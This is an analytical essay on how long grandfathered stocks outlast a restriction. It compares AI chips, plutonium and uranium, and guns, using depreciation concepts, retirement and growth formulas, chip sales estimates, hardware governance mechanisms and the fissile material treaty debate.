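# How long existing stocks outlast a technology restriction: durability, depreciation and AI chips

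## Exempted stocks and the different meanings of lifespan

Governments that restrict a technology usually limit what people may make, sell or import from a certain date, and leave alone what people already hold. The items held on that date are the legacy stock, and exempting them from the new rule is called grandfathering. Grandfathering is attractive because owners bought their goods lawfully, confiscating or refitting those goods costs money, and a law that threatens nobody's property passes more easily. But it leaves a gap in the restriction for as long as the exempted items matter.

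Suppose farmers in an invented country own 100,000 diesel pumps, all of which leak fuel into the groundwater. Parliament requires a sealed tank on every pump sold after 1 January but lets farmers keep the pumps they have, so the groundwater is no safer the next day. If pumps last about five years, nearly all the leaky ones will be scrapped within a decade, but if they last forty, some will still be running a generation later. If sealed pumps cost more, farmers will also repair old pumps they would otherwise have thrown away. And if farming expands until the country has 200,000 pumps, the leaky share could fall to half while all 100,000 leaky pumps are still in use, so the lower share would not mean less pollution.

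### Four lifespans

Much of the disagreement about how long things last comes from measuring different things. Physical life is the time until an item stops working and nobody repairs it. Economic life is the time until an item earns less than it costs to run, or less than a replacement would earn in its place. The OECD's *Service Lives and Retirement of Assets*, a guide for statisticians who measure capital stocks, treats asset life as economic and notes that it can change while the asset stays physically the same. The OECD also counts the years that an asset spends with second-hand buyers. Those years count for a legacy stock too, since selling an old item does not retire it.

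Whether a computer chip is worth running depends a good deal on how it compares with a replacement. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), describes a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity. A newer, more efficient chip could earn several times as much revenue from each kilowatt an old chip uses, so the old chip can become uneconomical to run even if it still works perfectly.

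Some analysts use a stricter test and ask whether revenue still covers the purchase price, running costs and cost of capital together. Fortune (2026) reports that an analyst named Brightman, using that test, finds that AI hardware loses its value in about three years. Nvidia's H100 chip returned 137% in its second year and minus 34% in its fourth. Those figures measure whether the chip was a good purchase, not when its owner will switch it off. Switching it off doesn't recover the purchase price, so a chip that brings in more than its electricity and upkeep is still worth running if nothing better could take its place.

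Accounting life is the period over which a company spreads an asset's purchase cost in its books. According to ACT Wiki's *Useful life*, under the international standard IAS 16 managers choose this period after weighing expected use, wear, obsolescence and legal limits on use, and auditors check the choice. The standard allows the period to be shorter than the asset's economic life because a company may plan to dispose of the asset while it is still useful, according to ACT Wiki's *Economic life*.

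Relevant life is the time during which an item can still do what the restriction is meant to prevent or govern. Regulators need to know this lifespan, but accountants and engineers have no reason to measure it. It depends on the rule, so the same object can be past its relevant life under one law and well within it under another.

The A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2020, shows how much the four lifespans can differ. Most A100s still work. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites one research cluster whose operators physically replaced about 0.36% of their A100s a year. A100s also still rent for more than they cost to run. By Zeoli's figures, one rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in September 2026 and cost about $0.40 an hour to run. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves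 Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. That is nine years after the model's launch, though the particular chips may be younger.

Large cloud companies defend a six-year depreciation schedule, which some investors think is too generous. On that schedule, the oldest A100s, bought in 2020, reached a book value of zero in 2026 while still earning rent.

Whether an A100 can still do what a rule targets depends on the rule. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, measured how long chip designs stay in use for frontier training, defined as training models that rank among the ten largest by computation when released. For five designs from 2017's V100 onwards, the median time from a chip's release to its last such model was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Epoch AI assumes that the A100 has already trained its last frontier model. These times are measured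 from when the design goes on sale, so a chip bought two years later gets less time at the frontier. For a rule about the largest training runs, the A100's relevant life appears to be over.

Chips stay relevant for longer under a rule about who may run AI models. Bader, an expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), estimates that chips spend only 18 to 24 months on training, then around five more years on inference, which means answering users' queries with a finished model. The *Compute Forecast* from the forecasting project AI 2027 sets its minimum for AI-relevant hardware just below the A100, so every working A100 still counts.

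### Four kinds of stock

Fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, lasts indefinitely on any timescale relevant to a treaty. Firearms last for decades, refrigeration equipment for years to decades, and AI chips for a few years. Refrigeration equipment also leaks refrigerant and needs refills, so restricting refrigerant can affect existing machines.

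These are rough starting assumptions, and the figure for chips is the least certain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a lifetime of around three years. DeStefano, another expert in *The big wrinkle*, expects chips to break down after five to ten years but to make economic sense for only three to five. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts useful life at one to three years, although the physical-wear part of that estimate relies on one unnamed Google architect. Estimates range from one year to ten partly because of real disagreement about the hardware and partly because the lifespans above are confused with one another.

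### AI chips and the features that a rule might require

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor that performs huge numbers of calculations in parallel, which is most of the work in training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known kind, and Google's TPUs are another. Chips differ so much in performance that their number is a poor measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

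By January 2026, cumulative AI chip sales worldwide had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If a government required a new safeguard in every AI chip sold from tomorrow, buyers would already own a stock at least that large, minus any chips they had scrapped.

The safeguards under discussion are hardware-enabled mechanisms: features built into a chip or its server that can report or limit how the chip is used. The iPhone has one, which keeps unauthorised applications off the device. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes three for AI chips:

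- Location verification, in which the chip answers signals from servers in known places. The delay in its reply sets a maximum distance from each server, enough to show, for example, that the chip is not in China.
- Bandwidth bottlenecking, which lets only a limited number of chips exchange data at high speed and so caps the size of the cluster that can train a model.
- Offline licensing, in which the chip uses up a digital permit as it computes, then slows down or stops until it gets another.

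Licensing shows why such features are hard to add afterwards. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip has to check that a licence comes from the real issuer, is not an old one being reused, and was issued for that chip. To do this, it needs the issuer's public key (a number for checking digital signatures) in memory that nobody can rewrite, a lasting record of the last licence it accepted, and a permanent identity number. The chip's owner has physical access to the hardware and perhaps a strong motive to defeat the mechanism, so a software patch that the owner can remove offers little protection.

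A chip made before the mandate will generally lack these parts and in that sense is ungoverned, though some controls might still be possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists some approaches that inspectors with temporary physical access could apply to existing chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests that updates to firmware, a chip's built-in software, could put an early form of licensing on chips bound for export. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates those counters the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary, because Nvidia built them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them.

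The legacy stock will also be larger by the time a mandate starts than it is today. CNAS estimated that robust mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips would have them. Every chip sold without them before the mandate will be exempt, so O'Gara and colleagues want the work done quickly and especially value anything that engineers can retrofit. The four-year deployment figure presumably already includes a guess about how fast new chips will outnumber old ones.

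A rule can exempt old chips without mentioning them. The *Chip Security Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require chips to have location verification before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip already in a foreign data centre would be exempt from this requirement as long as it stayed with its owner.

### The claim that fast depreciation solves the problem

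One argument for exempting existing AI chips from a new restriction is that they lose value so fast that the exemption does little harm. On this view, guns and plutonium outlast the governments that regulate them, but a chip exempted this year will be obsolete before the new rule has fully taken effect. If that is right, governments could simply wait rather than find, refit or buy back millions of chips.

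Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes close to this position. Gomes grants that chips without safeguards will keep running for a substantial period and calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one". If every new accelerator carries the required mechanism, the ungoverned share of the world's computing power will fall as new chips spread. Gomes compares this with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, and with the end of leaded petrol. In both cases, governments set stricter standards for new production and accepted a transition of several years.

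The argument about fractions is weaker than the claim about depreciation and can hold without it. The ungoverned fraction falls whenever production grows, even if nobody retires an old chip, just as the leaky pumps fell to half of the total. Depreciation lowers a chip's price but not its ability. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, by Zeoli's account, and the going rate has since dropped by more than 60%. The chip still performs as many operations per second, and a buyer who could not have afforded it in 2020 may be able to now.

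So the claim depends on several questions that the word "depreciation" tends to run together:

- How quickly do old chips leave use, and how much of the fall in their share comes only from growth in new ones?
- Do chips wear out under heavy use, or do they stop only when their owners decide to replace them?
- When do owners make that decision, and do the old chips then go to scrap or to someone else?
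- Does the restriction itself delay retirement? If safeguards make new chips dearer or less attractive, owners have a reason to hold on to old ones, a response that economists call the Gruenspecht effect.
- What can an old chip still do? CNAS points out that, as chips and algorithms improve, developers need less and older hardware to build a model with any given dangerous capability. The relevant life of a chip could then lengthen while its price falls.
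- Does the harm depend on the ungoverned share of all computing power, or on a fixed quantity that is enough for someone to do damage however much everyone else owns? The ozone layer and leaded petrol are cases where each reduction in the total brought some benefit. A stock of plutonium that is large enough for one bomb remains large enough for one bomb.

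## How fast an exempted stock shrinks: retirement and growth

An exempted stock matters less as its owners retire old items and as they or others buy new ones. The retirement rate is the share of surviving old items that go out of use each year. Dilution is the fall in the old items' share of the total as new ones arrive. A short formula can separate the two effects.

In the leaky diesel pump example, farmers own 100,000 leaky pumps when the rule starts and scrap 10% of the survivors each year, so 90,000 remain after one year and 81,000 after two. The total number of pumps, including new ones, grows by 20% a year, to 120,000 and then 144,000. The leaky pumps' share therefore falls to 75% after the first year and 56% after the second.

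To write this generally, let S₀ be the stock on the day the rule starts, d the retirement rate, and G the number by which the total stock multiplies each year (1.2 for the pumps). After t years:

- Legacy quantity = S₀(1 − d)ᵗ
- Total stock = S₀Gᵗ
- Legacy share = S₀(1 − d)ᵗ ÷ S₀Gᵗ = ((1 − d) ÷ G)ᵗ

S₀ cancels out of the last line, so the share follows the same path whether a government exempts a thousand items or ten million.

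### A gun-like stock and a chip-like stock

Suppose, to take round numbers, that gun owners retire 1% of their old guns a year and the total number of guns grows by 2% a year. Old guns' share of the total is then multiplied each year by 0.99 ÷ 1.02, or about 0.97. If that share starts at 100%, it is still 74% after ten years and 41% after thirty.

Suppose owners of a chip-like stock retire 10% of it each year while total computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated in January 2026. The legacy share then falls to about 27% after one year, 7% after two and 2% after three.

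In this example, the legacy share falls faster for chips than for guns mainly because the total stock of chips grows so quickly, although chips also retire ten times as fast. If owners retired no chips at all, the legacy share would still fall to about 2.8% in three years, whereas if they retired 10% a year and the total stayed constant, it would be 73%. Retirement alone would match the effect of growth only if owners scrapped 70% of their remaining chips every year.

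So most of the fall in the legacy share comes from growth in the total stock, which depends on continued production. If factories made only enough chips to replace the retired ones, the legacy share would fall by 10% a year. If they made none, and old and new chips retired at the same rate, the share would stop falling because the total would shrink as fast as the legacy stock.

### Why retirement is rarely constant

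A constant retirement rate implies that a ten-year-old item is no more likely to leave use this year than a new one, which is rarely true of real equipment. Some units have manufacturing defects and fail within weeks, while others run for years and then wear out.

Engineers often describe these patterns with a Weibull curve, in which the share of items surviving to age t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). The parameter λ sets the timescale, with about 63% of items retired by age λ, and k determines how the risk of retirement changes with age. When k is below 1, the risk falls with age, as it does when defective units fail early. When k equals 1, the risk is constant, and when k is above 1, it rises, as it does with wear. Equipment with both early failures and later wear needs a combination of curves, and a plot of its risk against age looks like a bathtub seen from the side.

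The three stocks below all have the same median life, 6.6 years, which is what a constant 10% retirement rate produces.

| Pattern | k | Surviving after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early failures | 0.5 | 76% | 63% | 43% |
| Constant risk | 1 | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| Wear-out | 3 | over 99% | 94% | 9% |

A regulator who knew only the median life could therefore badly misjudge how many items remain, both soon after the rule starts and much later.

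How fast an exempted stock shrinks also depends on how old its items are when the rule starts. If a stock has multiplied by 3.3 every year for some time, about 70% of it is less than a year old and 91% is less than two years old. If chips mostly wear out with age, few would be old enough to leave use in the first years of an exemption. A stock of guns accumulated over generations includes guns of all ages, so some are always close to wearing out.

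The choice of retirement curve makes little difference to the legacy share of chips. If every chip were new when the rule started and capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the legacy share after three years would be 1.7% with early failures, 2.0% with a constant rate and 2.6% with wear-out. But about 50% more exempted chips would still be working with wear-out than with early failures.

### How many AI chips there are

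Chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates much of this from revenue and prices. For Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it splits the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models using comments in earnings reports, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For Google's TPUs, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, and estimates the price from production costs and profit margins.

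The one good check on the Nvidia figures is a statement by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. Where Epoch AI gives ranges, most span roughly a factor of two.

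Epoch AI's January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents did not include all of the last quarter of 2025. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million by the end of 2025.

Not all of those chips were running at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in use if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. On these figures, exempting every chip already sold would cover 4 to 8 million more H100-equivalents than exempting only chips already in operation.

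### Stock and flow

The growth rate in the chip example is based on quarterly sales, which are a flow, while the stock is everything sold so far minus what owners have retired. Epoch AI describes total available computing capacity as growing about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), but it got that number by fitting an exponential trend to the capacity sold in each quarter.

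Recent sales can greatly understate an older chip's share of the existing stock. In Epoch AI's table, the H100 and H200 made up only about 3% of the capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025, but about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022.

Growth in the stock can stand in for growth in sales if sales have grown at a steady rate for long enough, but chip sales have not. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The January estimate of 3.3 includes that surge, so it overstates current growth in sales.

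Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

When sales growth slows, growth in the stock slows later. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. A stock that tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents gained about 13 million during the year. If additions grow 2.5 times in 2026, to about 33 million, the stock reaches 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. If additions grow at the same rate the next year, the stock grows about 2.6 times, and its growth continues to slow towards 2.5 times a year. The newest estimate is close to this projection. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that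 computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

### The chip example with slower growth

The next table keeps the 10% retirement rate and changes only growth.

| Yearly growth in total capacity | Legacy share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until share is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 27% | 7% | 2% | 2.3 years |
| 2.5 times | 36% | 13% | 5% | 2.9 years |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 36% | 22% | 5.9 years |
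| None | 90% | 81% | 73% | 28 years |

Lowering the annual growth factor from 3.3 to 2.5 more than doubles the exempted stock's share after three years, but the share is still small, so the general argument about dilution holds with the newer data. The argument would be weaker at a growth factor of 1.5, which is a less arbitrary figure than it may seem.

The computing capacity sold each year grows because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more computing. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that capacity sold grows about 2.5 times a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the recent trend. If spending stayed flat and performance per dollar kept improving at the same pace, capacity sold would grow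 about 1.5 times a year. The stock's growth would take a few years to slow to that rate.

Spending can't rise by 70% a year for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. So a government that exempts today's chips and relies on new ones to shrink their share of the total is partly betting that the investment boom will last a few more years.

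The result also depends on how one measures capacity. H100-equivalents count operations per second, but newer chips' performance at some kinds of work has improved faster than their operations per second. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines chip sales with an index of how well chips perform when running AI agents. Capacity for that work grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. With no retirement, the chips that existed at the start of the year would provide 38% of raw capacity at the end, but only 22% of the capacity for running agents.

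The legacy share is higher when measured by number of chips than by computing capacity, because the average new chip is more powerful than the average old one. In one quarter of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing capacity doubled. The number of chips would matter to inspectors who had to find every exempted one.

### What Epoch AI says about retirements

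Epoch AI leaves depreciation out of its growth estimate because, according to a note under the estimate, the effects are "negligible since compute quantities are growing far faster than they depreciate." Elsewhere it says that it does not explicitly account for retirements, that they probably have only a small effect on the cumulative total, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. These claims are narrower than the claim that chip failures hardly matter, which Epoch AI's figures are sometimes used to support.

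Ignoring retirements is reasonable when estimating the world's total stock of AI chips, because the estimates can be off by much more than the error this adds. Suppose owners retire 10% of their chips each year and sales have grown steadily for a long time. Ignoring retirements then makes the total about 4% too high if sales multiply by 3.3 each year, and about 7% too high if they multiply by 2.5.

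But the error grows as sales growth slows. If sales grew by only 20% a year, ignoring retirements would eventually make the total about 50% too high. Epoch AI started its Nvidia data in 2022 because it assumed that chips probably last three to six years and that earlier sales were small compared with later ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that Nvidia's new flagship chips make up most of the existing computing power from its chips within three years of release. None of this shows how long a particular chip lasts, because retirements would be just as negligible in a fast-growing total if every chip ran for twenty years.

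### A smaller share of a larger total

The historical data allow a rough test of the formula. Suppose a government had exempted every AI chip sold by the end of 2023. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 3.2 million chips from Nvidia and Google, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents. (The real number was somewhat higher, because the table has no figures for years before 2022 or for other makers before 2024.) Two years later, total sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the exempted chips made up about 8% of that. With growth of 3.3 times a year and no retirement, the formula predicts 9%. The 8% figure also assumes that no chips were retired, so the exempted chips' share fell entirely because of new sales.

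An owner's legacy share can differ greatly from the global one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. New chips in American data centres lower the global legacy share but do not change the mix of chips in a country that has stopped importing them. An owner who buys no new chips has a legacy share of 100% for as long as the old ones run, and anyone trying to avoid the new rule has an obvious reason to buy none.

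Growth before a rule starts enlarges the exempted stock, while growth afterwards reduces that stock's share of the total. A rule that took effect at the end of 2025 would have exempted about 20 million H100-equivalents. If additions grow 2.5 times in 2026, waiting one more year raises that to about 53 million. The exempted share starts at 100% in either case and then falls at nearly the same speed, so a regulator who looked only at the share would see almost no disadvantage in waiting.

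Suppose the rule had started at the end of 2025, with owners retiring 10% of the exempted stock a year and total capacity growing 2.5-fold a year. By the end of 2028, the exempted stock would be about 5% of total capacity, but 14.6 million of the original 20 million H100-equivalents would still be in use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Retirement would account for the whole loss of 5.4 million, because growth in total capacity lowers the exempted share without removing any chips.

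## Stocks that barely wear out: fissile material and firearms

Stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium hardly shrink unless a government decides to destroy them and pays for the work. Guns drop out of use without such a decision, but so slowly that nobody has managed to measure the rate.

### How little decays in a century

The usual fissile materials, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, both come from natural uranium. Reactors turn some of it into plutonium. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons depend on, from less than 1% in natural uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%, though weapons typically use about 90%.

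Both materials are radioactive, so they slowly decay. An isotope's half-life, T, is the time in which half of its atoms decay, and the fraction left after t years is (1/2) raised to the power t/T. For plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, T is about 24,000 years, so 99.7% is left after a century ((1/2) raised to the power 100/24,000). The table compares the two weapon materials with two isotopes that decay within a human lifetime.

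| Isotope | Half-life | Decays in one year | Decays in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 704 million years | 0.0000001% | 0.00001% |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,000 years | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| Plutonium-241 | 14 years | 5% | 99% |
| Tritium | 12.3 years | 5.5% | over 99% |

Eight kilograms of plutonium-239 would lose about 23 grams in a century, and most of that would turn into uranium-235, which can also fuel a bomb. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 would lose about 2.5 milligrams in the same time.

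Plutonium-241 makes up less than 1% of the plutonium produced for weapons, but it can exceed 10% in plutonium freshly separated from the spent fuel of power stations. It decays into americium-241, whose gamma rays make old plutonium more hazardous to handle and harder to turn into reactor fuel. Owners can remove the americium chemically, so the decay makes an old stock more expensive to use, but a weapons programme could still use it.

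Most modern warheads contain a few grams of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that decays much faster than plutonium. As the bomb explodes, the tritium undergoes fusion and releases neutrons that cause more of the plutonium to fission. Without refilling, a warhead would lose three quarters of its tritium in 25 years. A government could in principle make warheads lapse by cutting off their tritium, but an owner can get round this for a long time. The United States made no tritium between 1988 and 2003 and reused tritium from warheads it was dismantling. Plutonium bombs can also work without tritium, as the one that destroyed Nagasaki did.

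### Weapon cores age, but their plutonium can be recast

A warhead's pit is a sphere or shell of plutonium at its centre, which ordinary explosives squeeze until it can sustain a chain reaction. In a hydrogen bomb, the pit's explosion has to set off a second, larger stage. If the first stage releases too little energy, the second fails completely, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. A small change in the metal could therefore cause the second stage to fail, even if almost all the plutonium remains.

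When a plutonium-239 atom decays, it emits a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking thousands of neighbouring atoms out of place. Most of them settle back, but helium and defects build up over decades. To study very old plutonium, scientists at the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories mixed in some plutonium-238, which decays much faster, so that many years' worth of damage built up in a few.

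Congress has asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to review this work several times. JASON concluded in a 2007 report that most types of US warhead had minimum pit lifetimes of more than 100 years, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal*. In 2012, Livermore reported no unexpected problems in samples with the equivalent of about 150 years of ageing.

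JASON sounded more cautious in 2019. It saw no "impending issues for the stockpile", but urged the government to resume making pits as soon as possible in case ageing turned out worse than expected, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020). The Government Accountability Office (2024), which audits federal programmes for Congress, said each type of warhead needs its own assessment because military requirements and operating conditions differ.

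The newest review is JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), of which the government released only a summary. After 2010, researchers began to see some effects of ageing, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. But the stockpile's plutonium "appears to be aging slowly", and the changes so far give no reason to doubt the weapons' present performance. JASON expects updated assessments for each weapon by 2030. The Arms Control Association, in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, suggests that the findings may complicate the case for making 80 new pits a year.

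This debate matters less than it may seem for a government that wants to limit what others can build. JASON defines a pit's lifetime as ending when ageing causes an unacceptable loss of performance margin in a particular weapon. That standard is demanding because the military wants to be sure of a warhead's full yield, and a pit that fails it could still produce a devastating explosion. Its owner can also melt it down, purify the metal and cast a new one. The United States stopped producing plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s, so its new pits will contain old plutonium. The stock of plutonium that a treaty might exempt would therefore remain usable after the pits made from it wore out.

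### Why dilution and obsolescence do not help

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, plans its inspections around significant quantities. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the agency's definition of a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

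A significant quantity is an absolute threshold, since 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb however much the rest of the world produces. The share formula therefore doesn't measure the danger, which depends on how much material is left and who has it.

The material also does not become outdated. A plutonium atom made in 1950 is identical to one made yesterday, and better weapon designs can make an old stock more useful. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but the US government has since disclosed that 4 kilograms can be enough for a weapon. A 24-kilogram stock that was enough for four bombs in 1945 could therefore be enough for six.

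The world has far more than that. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, published estimates for the beginning of 2025 in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026):

| Material | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,100 tonnes | 140 tonnes | 1,240 tonnes |
| Separated plutonium | 140 tonnes | 430 tonnes | 570 tonnes |

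The 140 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons amount to 17,500 significant quantities. If governments destroyed 99% of it, the remaining 1.4 tonnes would still amount to 175. Russia holds about 88 tonnes and the United States 38.4, together 90% of the total. France has about 6 tonnes, and Britain and China around 3 each.

The material in the "not available" column is unavailable for weapons mainly because its owners have promised not to use it that way. IPFM puts plutonium there if it came from outside a weapons programme or if its owner has agreed or declared that it won't go into weapons. Only 165 of the 430 tonnes are under international safeguards or monitoring. The column also includes 25 tonnes that Russia pledged to keep out of weapons under an agreement with the United States. Russia formally left that agreement in October 2025, after the date of the estimates. Material can also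 return to weapons after decades outside the arsenal. France has said that it will make new weapons, as necessary, from material it freed up when it cut its arsenal in the 1990s.

### Getting rid of it

The largest deliberate reduction began in 1993, when Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sell the product to the United States. Russian plants mixed it with uranium containing much less uranium-235 until the uranium-235 share fell below 5%, which is suitable for a power station but useless for a bomb. American utilities bought the diluted uranium as fuel, and for much of the programme it supplied about a tenth of US electricity. By the end of 2013, the plants had diluted all 500 tonnes, enough for 20,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each. Radioactive decay alone would have removed about 10 grams over the same twenty years.

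The programme blended down an average of 25 tonnes a year. At that pace, blending down the 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium still in weapons or available for them would take 44 years, assuming the owners wanted to.

Uranium was also easier to get rid of than plutonium. Reversing the blending would require enriching the uranium again in a large, specialised plant, and the blended uranium was worth money. Plutonium can't be made safe by blending its isotopes, because almost any mixture of them can make a bomb. Its owner has to burn it in a reactor or bury it in a form that makes recovery difficult. Reactor fuel made with plutonium usually costs more than ordinary uranium fuel, so somebody has to pay the difference.

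Plutonium disposal has gone badly. Russia suspended its part of the US–Russian programme in 2016 and has been fuelling its breeder reactors with civilian plutonium instead of weapon-grade material, according to IPFM. The United States ended its plan to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. Civilian stocks have not shrunk much either. Britain reported owning 116.8 tonnes in both 2023 and 2024, while Russia's civilian stock rose from 64.9 to 66.1 tonnes, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

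### Why existing stocks divide states over a production ban

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. More than thirty years later, serious negotiations have not begun, and the treatment of existing stocks is one of the main reasons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where the talks would take place, works by consensus. Its 1995 negotiating mandate left the treatment of stocks open so that states could argue about it during the talks.

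The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India have favoured a ban on future production only. The argument for this is that a cap is worth having even without reductions, and that a treaty covering existing stocks would drive away the states that own most of the material. Pakistan has blocked negotiations since 2009, arguing that a production ban would lock in India's larger stocks, including material that India could later divert to weapons. IPFM estimates that India owns about 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, which IPFM doesn't count as directly available for weapons because India uses it as breeder fuel.

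Durability makes this disagreement hard to settle. If plutonium lost half its military value every ten years, Pakistan could accept a temporary disadvantage and wait. But a treaty that exempted today's plutonium would exempt it for good, so any state that signed with a small stock would stay behind more or less permanently. States that expect to sign also have a reason to build up their stocks first. India and Pakistan are both still producing material for weapons.

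### How long guns last

Guns are less durable than fissile material. They rust, break and get lost, and police melt some down. But most can survive harsh treatment, and with a little care they can stay usable for centuries, according to *Completing the Count* (2007) by the Small Arms Survey, a research organisation in Geneva. Broken guns can often be repaired.

Researchers usually assume that 1% of guns leave circulation each year, a figure that began as a guess. The economist Philip Cook, who surveyed American gun owners in the 1990s, told the gun-violence news outlet The Trace (2023) that he chose 1% as "a conservative 'what-if' calculation" because the rate was clearly above zero and unlikely to be as high as 5%. He applied it to a century of records on guns made, imported and exported, and got a total close to the one from his survey.

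Aaron Karp of the Small Arms Survey reached the same number by assuming that a typical gun lasts 100 years. In 2024 he told Emel Okur, an analyst at New Zealand's firearms regulator, that there was still no scientific basis for any such estimate. Okur's *Estimation of Civilian-held Firearms in New Zealand* (2025) also cites studies that assume 0% and 1.5%.

Small differences between these rates lead to very different stocks after a few decades. The table shows how many of 100 guns would remain at each rate, including 3%, which appears below as a policy scenario, and 5%, Cook's rough upper limit.

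| Loss each year | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 74 | 61 | 37 |
| 1.5% | 86 | 64 | 47 | 22 |
| 3% | 74 | 40 | 22 | 5 |
| 5% | 60 | 21 | 8 | fewer than 1 |

If 1% of the stock goes out of use each year, guns last 100 years on average, but half are gone after 69 years and more than a third last longer than 100.

The choice of attrition rate also affects national totals. By The Trace's count, manufacturers and importers have supplied more than 512 million guns to the US market since 1899. Subtracting 1% a year from 1946 onward leaves about 392 million, roughly 120 million fewer. A flat 1% rate assumes that new guns are as likely to leave the stock as old ones. Deborah Azrael, who runs national surveys of gun owners at Harvard, told The Trace that the rate might need to be lower for the years since sales surged.

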